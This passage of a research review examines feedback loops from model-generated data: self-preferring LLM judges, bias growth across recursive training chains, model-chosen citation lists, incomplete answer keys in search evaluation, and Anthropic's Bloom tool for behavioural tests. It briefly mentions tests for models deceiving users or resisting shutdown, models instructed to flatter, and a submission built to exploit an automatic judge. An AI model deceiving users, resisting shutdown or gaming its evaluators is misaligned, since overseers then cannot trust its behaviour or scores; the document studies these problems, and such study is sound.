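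A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On coding tasks, GPT-5's ratio was 20. GPT-5 judged 97% of the criteria correctly, so the ratio compares rare mistakes and is less serious than it sounds. The tests that better models fail also tend to be harder, which makes them harder to judge. When the researchers grouped the tasks by how hard they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and zero in the easiest. On a test of following instructions, only two of the twelve judges had a ratio significantly above 1.

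No program can check verdicts on HealthBench, so Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five models as the reference. Six judges were significantly more lenient with their own outputs than with those of unrelated models, and four were significantly harsher. GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 more points out of 100 than its treatment of other models would imply, which could change its place in a close ranking. In the instruction-following test, a vote among five judges from different families reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

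The study doesn't show what happens when the judge also writes the rubric, because physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria and the other tests already had their own. It also doesn't cover training. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make training on the judge's scores deteriorate sooner, but they leave that to future work.

None of these experiments provides direct evidence of a feedback loop through grading guidance, because none has a model that learned from generated rubrics write the next set. A test could train two otherwise identical models, one on generated rubrics and one on expert rubrics. Each would then write rubrics for new prompts, and researchers would count the expert criteria that each missed. If the model trained on generated rubrics missed more, the omissions would have passed through training.

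## Experiments that repeat the loop over several rounds

Several teams have trained chains of models, each on text that an earlier model wrote, to see whether a bias grows. The text was mostly news articles, biographies and answers, not question sets or rubrics. Some biases grew, while others levelled off or shrank.

### Political lean and the human data in the mix

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on 1,518 US news articles split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote its own version of each article by continuing the headline and every short block of text. The next model trained only on those versions, and the process repeated for ten rounds.

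A classifier labelled 53.7% of the articles as right-leaning when the model had trained only on human text. The share peaked at 67.6% in the sixth round and then levelled off. The models always chose the most likely continuation, which probably contributed to the increase, since Taori and Hashimoto showed that choosing the most likely output enlarges a majority. By the tenth round the text was largely incoherent, so the classifier's labels for the last rounds are less certain.

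Keeping human articles in the training data reduced the rightward lean. When the team put a tenth of the human articles back into training each round, the right-leaning share was 41.9% in the tenth round. It was 42.7% when the team kept all earlier data. An even split would be 33.3%. In a second experiment, however, the team started with only centrist articles and again put a tenth of them back each round, and the centrist share of the output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%.

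Wang, Wu and colleagues count this as a failure of the remedy. But the human articles they supplied were all centrist, so the model was moving closer to its human data even as its bias relative to a balanced press grew.

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, also found that the human data determined the direction of change. They ran chains of 20 models, each a fresh copy of one of four small models. They trained each model on 4,000 texts from a growing pool of human and generated text, and added new human text every round. The initial bias grew, shrank or reversed depending on the political lean of the human text.

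The amount of human text also affected the results. With one collection of tweets, quality and variety hardly changed when a sixteenth of the new posts were model-generated. Losses in both grew as the generated share rose to about half, then levelled off. Human text from one kind of website had little influence on what the models wrote for another. If the same is true across subjects, human-written history questions would do little to protect a model's chemistry questions from these losses.

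### Two studies with a human-data control

Repeated training can change a model even when all the data are human, so a loop experiment needs a control chain that trains on human text for the same number of rounds. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) included such a chain in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions, and then had it write new biographies for five rounds.

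In the "seeded" version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of each human biography, so on average about half of each text was human-written. In the "few-shot" version, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples. Training for each new model started from either the checkpoint (saved version) trained on human text or the latest checkpoint.

To measure bias, the researchers asked each model to choose between a person's real profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. They then calculated

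gap = √(average over professions of (accuracy for men − accuracy for women)²).

The table gives the gap in percentage points.

| Round | Human text, continue | Seeded, continue | Few-shot, continue | Seeded, restart | Few-shot, restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
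| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | – | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

Model-written biographies widened the gap, while human-written ones did not. It is less clear whether the gap kept growing. In the seeded chain that restarted, it rose by 4.3 points in the first round and by only 0.4 over the next four. In the few-shot chain that continued, it peaked in the second round and then returned almost to its starting level. By then that model scored 24.6% on MMLU, no better than guessing on a knowledge test with four options per question, so the gap may have closed because the model had become worse for everyone.

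Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before general ability does. After four rounds, the human-text chain scored 34.6% on MMLU, close to the 33.8% of the seeded chain that continued. Repeated training therefore explains most of the lost knowledge, but not the wider gap.

Other measures gave conflicting results. In the same seeded chain, one score for gender bias doubled, from 0.51 to 1.02. The share of sentence pairs in which the model found the stereotyped version more likely rose from 57.8% to 61.3% in the first round, but ended at 55.6%. Results for single professions also varied widely between rounds. In the seeded chain that restarted, the model did better on nurses' biographies when they described women, by 27, 15, 8, 49 and 12 points in successive rounds. Because only one chain is reported for each set-up, small differences between the columns mean little.

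In *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters and 5,000 medical research questions, each with a source text. In each of three rounds, a model answered all the questions, and the next model continued training on those answers. The control chains trained on the original human answers in every round. Bhandari and Lingthep ran each chain twice with different random seeds, and the results changed in the same direction both times.

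The researchers compared the diseases named in each answer with those in an expert-labelled reference, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and extra names. For the larger model, the score fell by 0.134 in the loop and rose by 0.010 in the control. The share of named diseases and chemicals that appeared in the source text fell by 0.241 in the loop and rose by 0.086 in the control. Answers in the loop grew from 42 to 60 words. The smaller model showed the same pattern more weakly.

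This experiment tracked lost content rather than social bias, so it is more relevant to omissions in question sets. The answers became longer but matched fewer of the reference's specific terms. The measures only match names, so a new name is not necessarily a medical error.

### When under-served users leave

In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) simulated disparity amplification in language models, in which badly served users leave and later models have less of their data to train on.

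In their main test, models continued news articles, and left-leaning articles represented the under-served users. The researchers lowered the left-leaning share of the prompts from 40% to 22% over three rounds. Because they set this schedule in advance, the test can show how losing users affects a model but not whether poor service would drive users away. The table gives the percentage of Llama 3.1 8B's continuations that leaned right on a balanced set of 1,000 articles.

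| Training data | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text, continue | 55.9 | 57.3 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Model text, continue | 55.9 | 63.3 | 68.1 | 71.4 |
| Human text, restart | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.0 | 60.9 |
| Model text, restart | 55.9 | 62.2 | 64.8 | 64.9 |

With human text, the right-leaning share rose by 4 to 5 percentage points as left-leaning articles disappeared. Model-written text added another 12 points when training continued from the previous round's model, and 4 points when each round restarted from the original base model.

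Wang, Cai and colleagues conclude that losing users can speed up the growth of the bias. However, they usually compare the chain that loses users with one that also reuses the same prompts every round. They ran a fairer comparison with Llama 2 7B, using a chain with new prompts and a constant left-leaning share. Its right-leaning output rose from 58.0% to 74.6%, slightly more than the 74.0% in the chain that lost users, while the chain with reused prompts reached 70.6%. The new prompts could therefore explain the faster growth. When the left-leaning share began at 20%, however, the chain that lost users ended higher than the constant one, at 69.3% against 67.8%, so the evidence is mixed.

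In a second test, creative-writing requests fell from 20% of the data to none over five rounds, and the models' preference for non-creative qualities in answers grew. A third test treated olympiad mathematics problems as the under-served group and school exam problems as the favoured one. The accuracy gap between them shrank, but overall accuracy also fell, so the gap alone would give a false impression of progress.

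### A remedy that rewards and reweights

To slow the growth, Wang, Cai and colleagues had the model write at least four answers to each prompt and scored them with

reward = 1 × fluency + 3 × agreement.

Fluency runs from 0 to 1. Agreement is +1 if the answer is similar enough to the article's real continuation and −1 otherwise. A perfectly fluent answer scores −2 if it differs too much from the real continuation, while a clumsy but similar answer scores about 3. The formula can include further rules.

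The method also gives more weight to the under-served group, because it keeps several answers to each of that group's prompts. If the group supplies a share r of the prompts, its answers make up 0.75 × (1 − r) of the training data. That is 45% when the group supplies 40% of the prompts, and 58.5% when it supplies 22%.

On the news test, this limited the bias better than three simpler ways of selecting answers, and better than keeping all earlier data. On the creative-writing test, keeping all earlier data worked better and held the bias close to its level with human text. The agreement rule needs a human continuation of every article, and a company that receives only its users' requests has nothing comparable. Reweighting also cannot help a group that no longer sends any prompts.

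### Restarting and continuing

The Llama 3.1 results suggest that restarting each model limits growth. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this on seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and contempt for people. ("Idempotent" means that repeating a step changes nothing further.) They trained a model to show a trait, then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. They counted a trait as growing if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points higher than the first model's, on a 100-point scale.

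Growth was rare when each round restarted from the original model, occurring in 12 of 270 chains that trained on documents. In the clearest cases, the models trained on only 30 documents a round, and the growth disappeared with 50. Growth was also hard to reproduce. When Roe and colleagues repeated one growing chain for superstitious optimism with ten new random seeds, none of the repeats grew. For flattery, five of ten repeats grew. With larger training sets, a trait could hold steady for 20 rounds. When traits grew, the text often broke down, in one case into strings of lucky emojis.

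The exception was direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model to favour one answer over another. Roe and colleagues always marked the latest model's answer as better than the original model's. Traits then grew reliably when each round continued training the previous round's model, but mostly stopped growing when training restarted each round.

Continuing alone does not always cause growth. Wang, Cai and colleagues used the same training method but picked the preferred answers for text quality alone, and the right-leaning share fell from 63.1% to 61.3% over three rounds of continuing. The results probably differ because Roe and colleagues' training pushed the model in the same direction every round. A rubric that always rewards the same omission could have the same effect. Restarting does not always help either, since Proskurina and colleagues' few-shot chain ended with a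 wider gap when it restarted than when it continued.

### Drift in successive sets of instructions

*Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues, 2025) came closer to reusing a question set but did not retrain the model. The team gave Google's Gemma-2-2b-it 50 instructions, such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse", and had it write five new ones from each. After three rounds there were 6,250. The team began with three levels of gender bias and tracked two measures. The first is the share of instructions much closer in meaning to the starting examples associated with one gender than to those associated with the other. The second is the share of gendered instructions that pair a pronoun with a stereotyped job.

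| Starting bias | Closeness in meaning | Stereotyped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.080 → 0.109 | 0.200 → 0.342 |
| Medium | 0.180 → 0.134 | 0.467 → 0.579 |
| High | 0.273 → 0.203 | 0.542 → 0.535 |

By the first measure, bias rose where it started low and fell where it started higher. Kattamuri and colleagues infer that the model's output moves towards a level of bias specific to that model, around 0.11 to 0.13. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) gives a similar account, in which repeated self-training strengthens a model's initial biases. But the high-bias chain was still at 0.203 when the experiment ended, above that range. The fall may also have a simpler cause, since the starting instructions define the measure and later instructions may just have moved away from their topics. By the second measure, bias grew in two chains and barely changed in the third.

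The team also tried adding gender-swapped copies of the instructions. This cut the average of a third measure, based on how confidently a classifier assigned a gender to an instruction, from 0.207 to 0.018. Without the swaps, however, that measure was higher for the least biased starting set (0.424) than for the most biased (0.057), so the reduction is hard to interpret.

### The missing experiment

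Most of these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, although Roe and colleagues tested some with up to 70 billion. Several of the chains ran for only three to five rounds, and the researchers chose the mix of human and generated data. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) points out that most such work follows a single model, whereas real training data come from many. Adding a second model may not help much. In an experiment by Wang, Cai and colleagues, the right-leaning share still rose from 61.6% to 71.8% when Llama 3.1 8B wrote half of the training data for a Qwen model.

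The larger gap is that no model in these chains trained on a generated question set or source list and then wrote the next one. Systems that generate their own practice problems come closest, but in R-Zero the model that writes the questions learns only from rewards.

An experiment to fill this gap could start with a subject whose proper mix of topics is known, such as a clinic's cases. A generator writes one question set and people write another of the same size. Researchers make a third by adjusting the generated set until its topics match the clinic's. Experts correct the answers in all three, so that wrong answer keys can't explain the results. Researchers then train three copies of one model, each on a different set, with everything else the same.

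Each copy then writes a new set from the same neutral prompt, and the researchers compare the set's topics with the clinic's cases. They repeat the cycle at least five times, with human authors writing a new set for the human chain each round. If the copy trained on the generated set covers rare topics less than the copy trained on the human set, training has passed on the bias. The bias is growing if that difference widens over the rounds, and the choice of topics caused it if the difference disappears in the adjusted chain.

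Each set would need about 900 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in rare topics from 20% to 15% of the questions. Roe and colleagues' failed repetitions are a reason to run each chain about ten times. The random seeds should also change between rounds, because *Break Step* (2026) reports that recursive training can resonate with sampling noise that repeats. A human-written test that never enters the loop would show whether scores on the generated tests hide a decline.

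The same design would work for source lists if the copies trained on the listed documents and then chose the next list. To study selection by score, researchers could train several versions of a model each round and keep the one that does best on the generated test, while a parallel chain keeps the one that does best on the human test.

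## Source lists compared with human choices, and their use as answer keys

Several studies have measured how the sources a model chooses differ from those people choose. These differences could be the first step in a feedback loop, but none of the studies trained a later model on the model-generated lists. A source list can also influence later models when it is used as an answer key, and researchers who test search systems have decades of experience with incomplete answer keys.

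### References written from memory

The largest comparison comes from Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* They gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of each of 10,000 papers published in leading journals from 1999 to 2021. The model had no search tool and had to name as many relevant works as each paper cited. The team requested 274,951 references, received 274,497, and found 116,939 of those (43%) in a bibliographic database. The true share is probably higher because the matching rules were strict.

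The GPT-4o references that existed were cited far more often than the ones people had chosen. About 90% were among the most cited 10% of works in their field and year. Over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share for the human references. The gap remained when the team compared GPT-4o's references with an equal number of the most cited works from the same paper's list, so GPT-4o was not simply naming the best-known part of each human list.

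GPT-4o also tended to cite works with short titles. Its references that existed mostly had one to three authors, while the human ones mostly had two to six. Its ten most common journals included *Cell*, *JAMA* and *Circulation*, which were not in the human top ten. The human list instead included *PLOS ONE* and *Applied Physics Letters*.

GPT-4o's references were more recent than the human ones overall because of the references it invented. The real ones had the same median year as the human references, with more works from 2000 to 2012 and fewer from before and after. A developer who deletes every source that doesn't exist would therefore remove the bias towards recent work but not the bias towards famous work, which may even get stronger because a model is more likely to remember the details of a famous work correctly.

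Checking each reference for relevance wouldn't expose the problem either. By an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, the titles GPT-4o suggested were about as close to the paper's subject as the human references were. But of the suggested references that exist, only 8.8% appeared in the paper's own list, and 28.7% were suggested for more than one paper. The model seems to have drawn repeatedly on a limited set of well-known works.

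Newer models also prefer highly cited works. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models fill each gap with the same number of works as the original. The works the models chose had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those people had cited for the same purpose (3.6 times for GPT-5.1). The team matched 86.7% of the human references to a database, compared with 39.5% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) to 81.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2) of the models' references.

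These models chose older works than people did, whereas GPT-4o's references were newer overall. The difference may arise because Liu and colleagues used papers that appeared after the models' training data ended. The models therefore knew little about the newest work those papers could cite.

The models' preference for older and more famous works was stronger where a paper disagreed with earlier research or claimed to improve on it. The works people cited for such contrasts were 2.25 years old and had 322 citations on average, compared with 3.07 years and 670 citations for background mentions. The models also wrote fewer contrasting sentences, between 10.7% and 17.2% of the total, against 19.3% for people. Another model did the labelling, but three human annotators found the same trend in a sample. A reading list from such a model could therefore leave out recent challenges to well-known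 work.

*Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* (2026) found little sign that people who write review articles prefer famous works, which could have helped defend model-generated source lists that favour them. When the researchers ranked highly cited or recent papers higher, their system generally recovered fewer of the works the reviews had cited.

### Gender, country and topic

Models do not necessarily add gender, racial or national bias when they recommend scholars. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?*, asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude and GLM, a Chinese model, for 50 important papers and 50 important scholars in each of four areas of AI. They found no significant difference in gender, race or country between the models' scholars and those on a reference list they had compiled from citation counts and manual screening. However, the reference list was mostly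 men, so matching it does not make a list balanced.

The test was also small. With two lists of 50 names, it would usually miss a rise in the share of men from 80% to 90%. At best, 20% of a model's recommendations matched the reference list.

Tian and colleagues found that the papers the models chose had fewer citations on average than those on the reference list. This does not contradict the results of Algaba and colleagues, because it is hard to exceed the average of a list that people compiled partly by citation count.

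The models covered a narrower range of topics than the reference list. They recommended mostly computing research and had difficulty with work that connects AI to other subjects. In language processing, for example, they largely missed important studies in educational psychology and cultural studies.

Jiangen He's *Who Gets Cited?* (2026) isolated the effect of authors' names by giving models the candidate references, so they needed neither memory nor search. Four models saw a paper's abstract and 20 to 48 of its real references, under invented male or female names, and picked the ten most relevant. Each reference appeared under both male and female names in different versions of the list, so its content could not explain a preference for either.

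If m and f are the rates at which a model selects works under male and female names, the bias is

(m − f) / (m + f).

Zero means no preference. GPT-4o averaged 0.042 in the comparison between men's names as the minority and women's names as the minority, meaning it chose works about 9% more often under male names. Two Claude models instead favoured whichever gender was in the majority, by about 3% to 6%. None of the four models showed a significant preference when the candidates were evenly split.

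An instruction to ignore gender had little effect. Hiding the names would remove the cue, but some selection tasks need author information. If a later list drew its candidates from an earlier one, the preference for the majority would increase any existing imbalance, as the tilted generator does in the two-topic illustration. The experiment covered only one round of selection.

### Lists found by search

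AI research assistants now commonly search for documents before choosing sources. Algaba and colleagues expected such systems to behave much like existing academic search engines and add few new patterns. Evidence from 2026 suggests that search does not remove the advantage of famous works, though this evidence is more limited than the evidence on lists written from memory.

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) tested how accurately models with search access filled in bibliographic entries for given works, not whether they would choose those works. The models got 92.7% of the details right for popular papers, 82.0% for little-cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025–26. A developer who discarded every entry with an error would therefore lose recent and little-cited works most often.

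*Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) examined the 262 references that one search-based assistant gave for ten queries. Many of the works were recent, and a substantial number were highly cited. The references came from 105 journals and other outlets, three of which supplied 29%. People writing on a narrow subject also rely on a few specialist journals, so this concentration does not establish a bias.

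*Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (Sahu, Charlin and Pal, 2026) directly compares a search system's source lists with human ones. The system has a model write search queries for a paper, follows the references of the papers it finds, and ranks all the candidates. In a test on 250 computer science papers, keyword search alone never found more than about 15% of the works the papers' authors cited. The full system found over 80%, but only when it could return 10,000 candidates per paper. Its best ranking method placed 22% of the cited works in the top 100.

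Much of the difference from human lists therefore arose after the search, when the system ranked the works it had already found. Following references could also bias the search toward famous and older works, because many papers lead to a famous work and references lead only to earlier work. Sahu and colleagues did not test for this bias.

One reason to question human reference lists as the standard is that a judge model rated 51% of the human references as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86% to 88% for the best automatic lists of the same length. But the comparison is biased towards the automatic lists, because the judge and the ranking methods both compared the full paper with each candidate's title and abstract, and so looked for the same kind of similarity. People also have good reasons to cite a standard algorithm or software whose abstract has nothing to do with their subject.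 Nobody checked the judge's ratings against human readers' ratings.

A second finding, which does not depend on the judge, is that people cited their own work or that of a direct co-author in 5.1% of cases, while the best automatic methods did so in about 2%. A model's list is therefore not always wrong where it differs from a human one.

### How an incomplete key penalises new systems

A source list becomes an answer key when developers score later systems by how many of the listed works those systems find. Tests of search systems have long used such keys. Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues (2025) explain in *Judging the Judges* that such a test needs a collection of documents, a set of queries, and relevance judgements that record which documents answer each query.

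People can't judge millions of documents for every query, so test organisers use *pooling*. Each participating system contributes its top-ranked documents, and people judge only those. Every document outside the pool counts as irrelevant.

Suppose systems A and B each contribute five documents, and judges find that documents 1, 3, 4 and 6 are relevant. System C, added later, returns three unjudged documents. Documents 8 and 9 are relevant, and 10 is not. The table gives the share of each system's results that count as relevant.

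| System | Documents returned | Score with the original pool | Score after judging the new documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 60% | 60% |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 60% | 60% |
| C | 3, 4, 8, 9, 10 | 40% | 80% |

System C is the best of the three but ranks last because it found relevant documents that A and B had missed. The older systems, A and B, also look more thorough than they are, since each appears to find three of four relevant documents when there are at least six.

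Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, evaluated re-rankers, which are models that re-order the results of a first search. On a 2021 test, human assessors had judged 97% of the top ten documents from an established re-ranker, RankLLaMA-7B, but only 76% of those from a newer one, Rank1-7B. Rank1-7B also scored lower (0.272 against 0.339 on a scale from 0 to 1). Meng and colleagues think many of its unjudged documents were relevant, so the test probably understates its quality.

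### Leaving out one family at a time

Researchers can measure this penalty by pretending that an existing system is new. In September 2026, Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues did this with 11 search systems in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*. Ten of the systems used one of five embedding models, which convert text into numbers so that a program can compare meanings. Each model was used alone in one system and combined with keyword search in another. The eleventh system used only keywords. GPT-4.1 judged every document that any system returned.

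The team then removed one family at a time and treated documents that only that family had found as irrelevant, as they would be if the family had arrived after the pool closed. They counted how many pairs of systems changed order and measured the largest loss on nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for relevant documents ranked higher in the top ten.

| Dataset | Subject | Ranking swaps | Largest loss |
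|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA | Finance | 8 | 0.033 |
| TREC-COVID | Pandemic research | 10 | 0.055 |
| FinRAGBench-V | Financial documents | 1 | 0.012 |
| Natural Questions | General knowledge | 0 | 0.008 |

Each dataset has 100 possible comparisons between a system in the removed family and one outside it, so even ten swaps are only a tenth of the total. Nelson and colleagues attribute the small effect on Natural Questions to greater overlap between the families' results. A search method that works very differently could be at a greater disadvantage. All 11 systems were fairly similar in design, and none used a re-ranker.

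Judging the newly found documents removed all 19 swaps. This result was almost guaranteed, because restoring the missing judgements recreates the full pool that served as the standard. It shows that the gaps caused the swaps, but not that GPT-4.1 judged the documents correctly. In a separate comparison, GPT-4.1's judgements and human judgements agreed on which of two systems was better in 78% to 91% of pairs, depending on the dataset. Most disagreements involved systems so close that the human judgements could not reliably separate them either.

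The procedure is cheap enough to repeat whenever a new system appears. Nelson and colleagues used it to compare 62 set-ups for a financial news service. The 766,350 judgements cost about $800, and the team never had to redo any of them.

Filling gaps can create a new bias if the old judgements came from people and the new ones come from a model. Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?*, treated each of 28 systems in a conversational search test as the newcomer and had GPT-3.5 judge the documents that only the newcomer had found. The more gaps there were, the further the newcomer moved from its proper rank. GPT-3.5 was more lenient than the human assessors, which benefited only the newcomer. In the example above, a lenient model that also accepted document 10 would give system C 100% instead of 80%.

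With Llama 3 as the judge, the number of gaps made little difference, so the effect depends on the model. When there are many gaps, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues recommend having one model judge the whole pool again so that the same standard applies to every system. Nelson and colleagues avoided the problem by using GPT-4.1 from the start. The 42 sets of model-written judgements that Rahmani and colleagues released also support this advice, since many ranked systems in a similar order but differed in how generously they scored.

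### When one model ranks and judges

Using one judge throughout does not help if the systems being tested also use that judge. Rahmani and colleagues call this *circularity*, where the same model ranks the documents and then judges which are relevant. The model's mistakes then count as correct, as they do when a model writes its own answer key.

The best-documented case comes from the 2024 round of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. The organisers used *UMBRELA* (2024), an open-source tool that has a language model grade how relevant a passage is to a query. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared the tool's judgements with those of people across 77 sets of results from 19 teams. The two ranked the systems similarly, with a Kendall's τ of 0.89, and Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that the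 tool could replace fully manual judging.

Clarke and Dietz (2024) disputed this in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. The overall figure included weak systems that any judge could tell apart from strong ones. Among the top 20 systems, τ was only 0.51, which means that people and UMBRELA disagreed on the order of about 24% of system pairs. One team had also submitted results designed to exploit an automatic judge, which ranked far higher with UMBRELA than with people.

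Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team adopted the tool. They re-ordered each system's results by UMBRELA's grades, then scored the new order using both UMBRELA and the human judgements. The table gives the agreement between the two sets of scores as Kendall's τ.

| Systems compared | Original results | Results re-ordered by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
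| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 when UMBRELA graded the passages, but only 0.68 to 0.72 when people did. The UMBRELA scores are inflated because a system that ranks passages by UMBRELA's grades has a perfect order by UMBRELA's standard, whether or not the grades are right. These scores bunch together near the maximum, so they are little help in telling which system is better.

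Re-ordering improved the results according to people as well. UMBRELA's grades therefore contained useful information, and a team would have good reason to adopt them even if it didn't want to game the test. Circularity is likely in practice because the better a judge is, the more useful it is as part of the systems it judges.

The evidence has limits. People had judged only 27 queries, so some of the disagreement is noise. Among the strongest systems, much of the disagreement existed before the re-ordering. The simulation also gave every system the exact grades later used to score it, which is an extreme case. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) draws a narrower conclusion from the same simulation, that a model can validly judge systems that do not themselves use such a judge.

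Meng and colleagues used eight re-rankers from three families as judges and found that each tended to rate itself and its own family highest. The RankLLaMA-7B judge ranked RankLLaMA-7B first and RankLLaMA-13B second, while the 13B judge reversed the order.

It is harder to say how much the Rank1 judges overrate their own family, because the human scores, the natural standard for comparison, probably underrate Rank1 when so many of its documents are unjudged. Missing human judgments and self-preference can both make the judges rate Rank1 higher than people do, and only judging the missing documents would separate the two effects.

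Abbasiantaeb and colleagues warn of a longer cycle, in which developers both train and test search systems on model judgements. Clarke and Dietz predict that automatic and human judgements will diverge as developers build model judges more deeply into their systems. Neither study tested its claim by training successive systems.

### From search tests to source lists

The pooling problem applies when developers use a model-written source list as an answer key, and it could be worse. A TREC pool combines results from many systems, and people decide which documents are relevant. A source list may come from a single model, with every work it omits counted as wrong.

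Suppose a field has 100 important works, 40 famous and 60 obscure. A model writes a list that contains 36 of the famous ones and 12 of the obscure ones. Two later systems then write surveys of the field. Survey X covers 30 famous and 10 obscure works, and Survey Y covers 20 famous and 30 obscure works. If the list includes the same proportions of the works in each survey as of the field, the results are:

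| Survey | Important works covered | Listed works covered | Share of the list | Share of the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 29 | 60% | 40% |
| Y | 50 | 24 | 50% | 50% |

A developer who used the list as an answer key would keep the system that produced Survey X, although Survey Y covers more of the field. About half of Survey Y's sources would also look like mistakes. Such choices, repeated over several generations of models, could favour systems that share the original list's bias toward famous works.

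Judging the unlisted works in each new survey would correct this comparison, as it did for search systems, but it can't reveal a work that no system finds. Combining lists from several models would help less than pooling does in search if the models share a preference, as all six did in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

The same circularity could in principle affect source lists. If the model that wrote a list also decides whether an unlisted work belongs on it, its preferences would shape both decisions. However, the TREC figures do not apply to source lists, because the simulated systems used the judge's exact grades, while a model that writes a list and later writes a survey would repeat only some of its choices.

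Most relevance judgements in search tests also concern one document at a time, while a source list has to represent a whole field. Sahu and colleagues scored their top 100 results for both relevance and variety, meaning coverage of different topics without repetition. The ranking method with the highest relevance score (57.6 out of 100) scored 65.3 for variety, while another method scored 39.8 for relevance and 79.7 for variety. A developer who looked only at relevance would have chosen the less varied list.

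Finally, a search test has a fixed collection of documents, so researchers can at least count how many of them nobody has judged. They can't do the same for a research field until the makers of a source list decide what the field includes.

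## What is known about model-built evaluations in practice

Developers also use model-built evaluations to test their own models before release. Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which has released two tools for building such tests, Bloom and Petri, and describes its testing in *system cards*, the reports it publishes with new models. Both tools mainly test behaviour, such as whether a model deceives users or resists shutdown. These tests have no answer key, so the results depend on which situations one model generates and what another classifies as misbehaviour.

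### How Bloom builds a test

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a tool that turns a short description of a behaviour into a full test. A researcher writes the description and can add example conversations. Models then do the rest in four stages:

1. Understanding: a model reads the description and examples, then writes an account of how the behaviour arises and why it matters. The later stages reuse this account.
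2. Ideation: a model writes the scenarios. Each one sets out the situation, the user, the target model's instructions, the available tools and how the behaviour might appear.
3. Rollout: a model acts out each scenario with the target. It writes the user's messages and makes up the results of any tools the target uses. It stops when the behaviour has appeared or the conversation reaches a set length.
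4. Judgment: a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and a further model summarises the whole set in a report.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues published rates for four behaviours in 16 models from several developers, using three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour. They designed and generated these tests in only a few days. They used Claude Opus 4.1 for all four stages, so its tendencies could affect the choice of situations, the conversations and the scores.

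Bloom normally generates new scenarios for each run, which makes the test harder to memorise. But the scenarios still reflect the generator's tendencies, so adding more could repeat the same situations, much as Alimaskina and colleagues' extra questions covered the same passages.

### What Bloom's own checks establish

Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom by instructing Claude Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 3.7 to show one of ten traits, such as flattery or concern for the welfare of inanimate objects. They did this because nobody knows how often a model flatters or deceives people across all its real uses, so they had no true rate to compare with Bloom's. They hid the instructions from the rollout and judge models, then checked whether Bloom scored the model higher on the trait with the instructions than without them. It clearly did for every trait except self-promotion, which the model showed about as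 often without the instructions.

This is good evidence that Bloom detects a strong, general trait. However, the altered models' instructions used the same description of the behaviour that Bloom received, and a model told to flatter people will probably do so in almost any scenario. It is much weaker evidence that Bloom detects a trait that appears only in situations the generator seldom writes about, which is where a selection bias would matter most.

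The team also scored 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. With only 40 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.1's correlation is roughly 0.74 to 0.93. Gupta and colleagues say these two models probably did best partly because the team had refined the judging prompts in response to their failures. Opus 4.1 and the human scorers agreed most consistently on very low and very high scores, which helps because the elicitation rate depends on a cutoff.

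All 40 conversations came from Bloom, so this comparison tests the judge and can't reveal situations that Bloom missed. A third check can't reveal them either. It found that the summarising model's ratings of variety rose when the researchers told Bloom to write more varied scenarios, but varied scenarios can still omit an important part of real use.

### How the choice of generator changes the result

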